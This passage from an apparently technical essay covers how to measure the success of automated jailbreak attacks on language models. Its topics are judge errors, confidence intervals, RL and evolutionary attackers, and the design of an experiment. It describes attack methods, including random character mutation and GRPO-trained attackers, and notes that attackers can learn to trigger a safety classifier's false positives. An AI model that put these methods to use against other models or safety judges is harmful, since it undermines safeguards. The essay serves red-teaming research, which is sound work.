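| True ASR per attempt | Recorded ASR | Recorded successes that are real |
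|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.0% | none |
| 1% | 2.9% | 31% |
| 2% | 3.8% | 48% |
| 20% | 19.6% | 92% |

At a true attack success rate (ASR) of 20 percent, false positives and false negatives nearly cancel. At 1 percent, more than two thirds of the recorded successes are false. A method with a true ASR of 2 percent therefore appears only 1.3 times as good as one with a true ASR of 1 percent, when it is actually twice as good.

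False positives inflate ASR much more when a case counts as solved after any one success. Suppose the target never fails and the judge wrongly marks 2 percent of attempts as successes, independently of one another. The chance of at least one false positive in 260 attempts is 1 − 0.98^260, or 99.5 percent, so a useless attacker would get an almost perfect ASR per case. In practice, most false positives probably occur in some of the cases, which would lower this figure. But an attacker that learns to trigger false positives would raise it.

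If researchers know s and f, they can correct the recorded rate. The formula in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) is equivalent to

estimated true ASR = (recorded ASR − f) / (s − f)

For the second row, this gives (0.0288 − 0.02) / (0.90 − 0.02) = 1 percent, which matches the true rate. But researchers have to estimate f. If the judge wrongly flags 4 of 200 harmless responses, the 95 percent interval for f runs from 0.8 to 5.0 percent, and the corrected ASR could be anything from zero to 2.4 percent. When successes are rare, it is better to have people check every flagged response, since there would be only about 29 in 1,000 attempts.

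The same judge can also make different errors for different methods. In an example by Chouldechova and colleagues, two targets each have a true ASR of 50 percent, and the judge is right about 80 percent of the responses from each. But it records an ASR of 46 percent for the first and 60 percent for the second, because its errors are mostly missed successful attacks on the first and false alarms on the second. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) therefore advises against applying one correction to every model in a comparison without a good reason. It also warns that even a small remaining bias can reverse the order of two nearly tied results.

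### How large are judge errors in practice?

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared automatic judges with human labels on 6,642 responses from four target models under five kinds of attack, including plain requests. On a set with equal numbers of harmful and harmless responses, four commonly used judges were on average only slightly better than chance. One of them, the HarmBench classifier, was right 45 percent of the time on Llama 3.1 8B's responses to plain requests.

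These figures exaggerate how often judges are wrong overall. People labelled only responses that another judge had already flagged as harmful, so the sample leaves out the many obvious refusals that any judge would get right. But flagged responses are exactly the ones that count as successes. By the paper's counts, people rated only 1,437 of the 6,642 as harmful, or 22 percent. (The paper prints the two percentages the other way round, but it also reports that harmless ratings were the most common.)

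The errors changed the ranking of attacks. In one comparison, an attack that tries up to 10,000 versions of a prompt with randomly changed characters had the highest recorded ASR, but the lowest after a correction for false positives. Responses also didn't become consistently more harmful as the attacks went on optimising. Tava's experiments used the HarmBench classifier both to reward the attackers and to measure their success, so part of the steep rise in success could come from the attackers learning what the classifier flags.

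Judges can miss real failures too. *Know Thy Judge* (Eiras, Zemour and colleagues, 2025) found that changing the style of responses could raise a judge's miss rate on harmful responses by up to 24 percentage points. An attacker that elicits harmful answers as stories may therefore look less successful than it is.

Researchers should rescore the results with a second judge that neither method used during its search. This catches attacks that exploit quirks of the first judge, but not errors that both judges share. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, the judges were sometimes almost unanimous and still wrong. Human reviewers therefore need to check a random sample of successes and failures for each method and target, without knowing which method produced them. The sample should include attacks from late in the search, when the attacker has had the most time to find the judge's weaknesses.

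The paper also recommends collecting several recorded successes for each request instead of stopping at the first. If each recorded success had a 22 percent chance of being real, independently of the others, ten would include at least one real success 92 percent of the time. The extra queries must count towards the budget.

### How much data is enough?

The unit of analysis should be the test case rather than the attempt, because attempts on the same case tend to succeed or fail together. Tava treats each harmful request and its eight attacks as one unit. To calculate an interval, it resamples the requests with replacement 2,000 times, using the same requests for the trained and untrained attackers each time. Treating all 208 attacks as independent could make the interval too narrow by a factor of up to √8, or about 2.8.

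For a single ASR per case, the Wilson interval works well even when successes are rare. With a rate p in n cases, the 95 percent interval is

[p + z²/(2n) ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/(4n²))] / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96

Evolutionary search solved 20 of the 144 banking cases against GPT-5-nano, so p is 0.139. The interval is centred at 0.148 with a margin of 0.057, so it runs from 9.2 to 20.5 percent. For GRPO's roughly 53 successes, it runs from 29.4 to 44.9 percent. The two intervals are almost 9 percentage points apart, so luck in the choice of cases can't plausibly explain the difference in success rates.

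The near-tie on Qwen3-4B is much weaker evidence. GRPO solved 34 of 80 cases and evolution solved 32. If the two results were independent, the 95 percent interval for GRPO's lead would run from −13 to +18 percentage points. A real difference of ten points in either direction could easily produce this result.

When both methods attack the same cases, a paired test makes better use of the data. McNemar's test, which Chen and colleagues use, considers only cases that one method solved and the other didn't. Suppose method A solves 40 of 100 cases and method B solves 30. With these same ASRs, the test's result depends on how many cases both methods solved. If A solved everything B did and ten more, the split is 10 to 0, and one that uneven would arise by chance 0.2 percent of the time if the methods were equally good. If both solved only 12 of the same cases, A alone solved 28 and B alone solved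 18, and a split that uneven would arise by chance about 18 percent of the time.

Researchers also need several random seeds. Chen and colleagues list just one for their main GRPO setup, but they train a new attacker for every case, so luck in training partly averages out. A reusable attacker needs more care because one lucky training run can affect all its results. Tava's three runs ended with first-attempt success rates of 85, 58 and 77 percent. The average is 73 percent, but with only three runs, the 95 percent confidence interval extends about 34 points in each direction. Five runs with the same spread would halve that margin.

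All these calculations assume that researchers fix the number of cases, the number of runs and the stopping point in advance. Tava set the criterion for a loss of diversity before training, but decided when to stop after seeing interim results that already met the diversity threshold. Tava acknowledges this and calls its intervals nominal.

### Implementation details in reinforcement learning

A poor implementation can make reinforcement learning look worse than it is. In the *RedRFT* benchmark, Zheng and colleagues gave five trained attackers the same version of PPO, an older relative of GRPO, so that they differed only in their rewards and constraints. Each attacker had 50,000 queries and three random seeds.

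The batch size is the number of attempts collected before each round of updates. In most experiments, training was more stable with batches of 256 than with batches of 64, probably because a larger batch better represents what the attacker currently writes.

Zheng and colleagues also conclude that attackers need both a KL penalty and LoRA, a technique that trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. Their main example supports LoRA more strongly than the penalty, because removing the penalty alone hardly changed the results, while removing both made them much worse.

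Gibberish can earn a high score without being a useful attack. Attackers with a limit on gibberish generally did better than attackers with a fixed penalty for it. A weight enforces the limit by rising when the attacker writes too much gibberish and falling when it doesn't. This weight could swing wildly under the usual update rule, but a different rule made it much steadier.

The attackers and targets in these experiments were all GPT-2 models, so the best settings may not suit modern models. The benchmark also didn't include evolutionary search. It does show that an untuned reinforcement learning attacker is a weak baseline, just as an untuned evolutionary search is.

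### Avoiding overfitting to the test

Tuning and testing on the same problems can also lead to evaluation overfitting. Whiteson, Tanner and colleagues (2011), in *Protecting Against Evaluation Overfitting in Empirical Reinforcement Learning*, define this as doing well in a test without doing well on the wider range of problems the test is meant to represent. In their extreme example, an algorithm for mountain car stores the best policy and never learns anything, yet it would beat every real learner on that task.

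Their remedy is to draw test problems at random from a stated distribution. They tried this with a learner that works out the range of its inputs. On a single fixed task this ability gives no advantage, because the designer can look up the range and build it in. So they created many versions of three standard tasks, tuned each type of learner on 25 versions and tested it on 100 others. The adaptive learner clearly beat one with a fixed, very wide range, and did about as well as one that was given the correct range for each version.

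In red teaming, the distribution would cover target models from several developers, several defences and several kinds of task. Researchers would choose all their settings on some combinations of model, defence and task, and report results only on the others. A developer who cares about only one model can use a much narrower distribution, since specialising in the problems that model presents is not overfitting.

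If the distribution is public, designers can still tailor their methods to it. Whiteson and colleagues therefore describe a secret version, in which a trusted third party keeps the test problems hidden. This suits competitions but is hard to use for comparisons over several years, because the problems must stay secret throughout.

They also warn against averaging scores that aren't on the same scale. A gain from 50 to 55 percent on an easy target may mean much less than a gain from 1 to 6 percent on a hard one. One alternative is the sign test, which counts how often each method wins. GRPO beat random mutation on all six of Chen and colleagues' targets. If the methods were equally good and the targets independent, one or the other would win all six only about 3 percent of the time. Several of the targets came from the same developers, though, so six wins are weaker evidence than that figure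 suggests.

### An experiment to separate the explanations

GRPO's lead on GPT-5-nano has several possible explanations, and one experiment could separate them by varying four factors independently.

| Factor | One level | Other level |
|---|---|---|
| Target difficulty | Best-of-n sampling solves about 60% of cases | It solves about 15% |
| Feedback | Success or failure only | Also a critic's grade and the target's response |
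| Related tasks | One, with a fresh start each time | 100, with weights or archive carried over |
| Model writing the attacks | About 1.5 billion parameters | The strongest open model the researchers can train |

This gives 16 combinations. In each one, GRPO, evolutionary search, best-of-n sampling and random mutation would attack the same 100 cases with the same total budget. The main result would be GRPO's lead over evolutionary search, in percentage points.

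| Explanation for GRPO's lead | Prediction |
|---|---|
| The mutator was too weak | The lead mostly disappears with the strong model, even on hard targets |
| Evolution lacked information | The lead shrinks when both methods get grades and can read the target's responses |
| Trained skill carries over | The lead is small on single tasks and large on 100, even though evolution keeps its archive |
| Training works better on hard targets | The lead grows with difficulty for both models, as long as some failures score higher than others |

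More than one explanation could be right, so the factors must vary independently. If GRPO's lead disappeared only when evolution had both a strong model and the target's responses, a mutator would probably need skill to use the extra information. If GRPO kept its lead on single tasks with the strong model and full feedback, the best remaining explanation would be that updating the weights is a better way to search.

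Difficulty is the hardest factor to control, because a target that is hard for a small attacker may be easy for a large one. Researchers should set the two difficulty levels using the small attacker and report best-of-n results for every combination. If nearly all cases succeed or nearly all fail, the methods will tie even if one is better.

The full design needs up to 1.66 million queries per random seed, or 8.3 million for five seeds. Several seeds are essential when the attacker carries its weights or archive across 100 tasks, because all 100 results then depend on a single run. Running open-weight targets on the researchers' own hardware would reduce the cost. Researchers could also begin with single tasks and success-or-failure feedback, and vary only the difficulty and the model. This smaller experiment would take at most 416,000 queries per seed and would be enough to show whether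 the small mutator explains most of GRPO's lead.
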